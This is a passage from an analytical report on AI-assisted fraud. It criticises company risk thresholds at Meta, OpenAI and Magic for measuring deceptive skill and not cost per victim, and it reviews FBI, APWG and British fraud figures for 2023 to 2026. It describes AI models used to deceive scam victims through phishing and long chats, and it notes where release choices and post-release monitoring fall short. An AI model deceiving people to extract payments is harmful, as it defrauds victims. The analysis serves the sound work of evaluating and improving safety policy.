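Most company thresholds are based on whether a model can do something difficult. Jackson and colleagues criticise this approach for treating a model as safe until it passes a fixed point, and for focusing on new kinds of attack while common ones may be getting worse.

A less skilled AI can find more victims on the same budget if each attempt costs little enough. Suppose one AI gets a payment from one person in 1,000 at a cost of $1 per attempt, and another gets a payment from one in 10,000 at a cost of one cent. The first spends $1,000 per victim and the second spends $100, so the second would find ten times as many victims for the same money. A test of deceptive skill would make the first look ten times more dangerous.

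A threshold based on cost per victim would avoid that mistake, and a few companies have used cost or time in their rules. Jackson and colleagues report that the AI company Magic set one of its hacking thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. An early OpenAI framework would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed that measure.

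Meta comes closest to setting a threshold for mass fraud. One outcome it wants to prevent is widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams". But in its scenario, AI runs the whole scam cheaply, including moving the money. An AI that handled only the first contact and the weeks of chat would not match that scenario, although most staff in the Myanmar division did that work.

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose would also miss mass fraud, because it applies only when a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They calculate that AI would add about $49.9 billion in harm even if it never completed the attack. That figure depends on the inputs they chose, but it shows how a hacking test can miss harm from phishing.

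Lowering the skill threshold would not solve this. A threshold low enough to include models capable of mediocre phishing would cover most models since GPT-4, including open ones that criminals can run themselves. Regulators would then have to decide which of hundreds of models added anything to what criminals already had.

How a company releases a model may matter more than how well the model deceives. Anterola and colleagues assume that ordinary safety filters would cut the $15 billion in harm from social engineering to $8.7 billion, that limiting access to verified users would cut it to $75 million, and that letting anyone download the model would double it to $30 billion. They have no measurements to support these numbers, but their calculation includes how many criminals can use the model, which a test of deceptive skill leaves out.

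Companies can also watch for volume after release, as Anthropic did with the dating apps. But no company can see the total when scammers use several services or run open models, so a rise in fraud across all of them would not cross any company's threshold.

### What happened from 2023 to 2026

Losses reported to the FBI have risen every year since ChatGPT came out, but they were rising even faster before. More attempts, better deception and easier cash-out would all raise losses, so the total can't show which of them was responsible. Other figures separate them a little better:

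| Main cause | Number of attempts | Share that succeed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More low-skill attempts | Rises | Stays level or falls | Stays level or falls |
| Better deception | Need not change | Rises | Stays level or rises |
| Easier cash-out | Need not change | Rises | Probably rises |

From 2020 to 2024, complaints to the FBI rose by only 9% while the average loss more than tripled, which doesn't look like the effect of more low-skill attempts. In 2025, complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, while the average loss rose by 7%. By the same logarithmic method that SaferAI used, the rise in complaints accounts for about 70% of that year's growth in losses. This is consistent with a growth in volume, but it is only one year, and a complaint isn't always a successful fraud.

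Counts of phishing websites give less support. Jackson and colleagues point out that APWG recorded 311% more attacks in the second quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2020. But much of that growth had come by April 2023, only a month after GPT-4's release, when APWG recorded more than half as many attacks in one month as in the whole second quarter of 2025. The second quarter of 2026 had 5% fewer attacks than the same quarter a year before.

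British figures fit the argument better, since scam attempts grew much faster than authorised fraud losses in 2025. In the first half of 2026, authorised fraud cases rose slightly faster than losses, so the average loss fell a little. Most of those cases were purchase scams, which need little deceptive skill. But criminals ran purchase scams long before AI, and the figures don't show how many of the cases involved AI.

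The dates also don't show that AI's skill was low throughout. Researchers found that AI had written only 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025, although models had been able to write good ones for two years. Criminals were slow to use the skill already available, so a fraud in 2026 may involve a model from 2023 or one that is far better. To test the timing, researchers would need to know which model the criminals used, how many people they approached and how many paid. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on total losses are too incomplete to measure even AI's total contribution, and separating the effect of its skill from that of its volume would be harder still.
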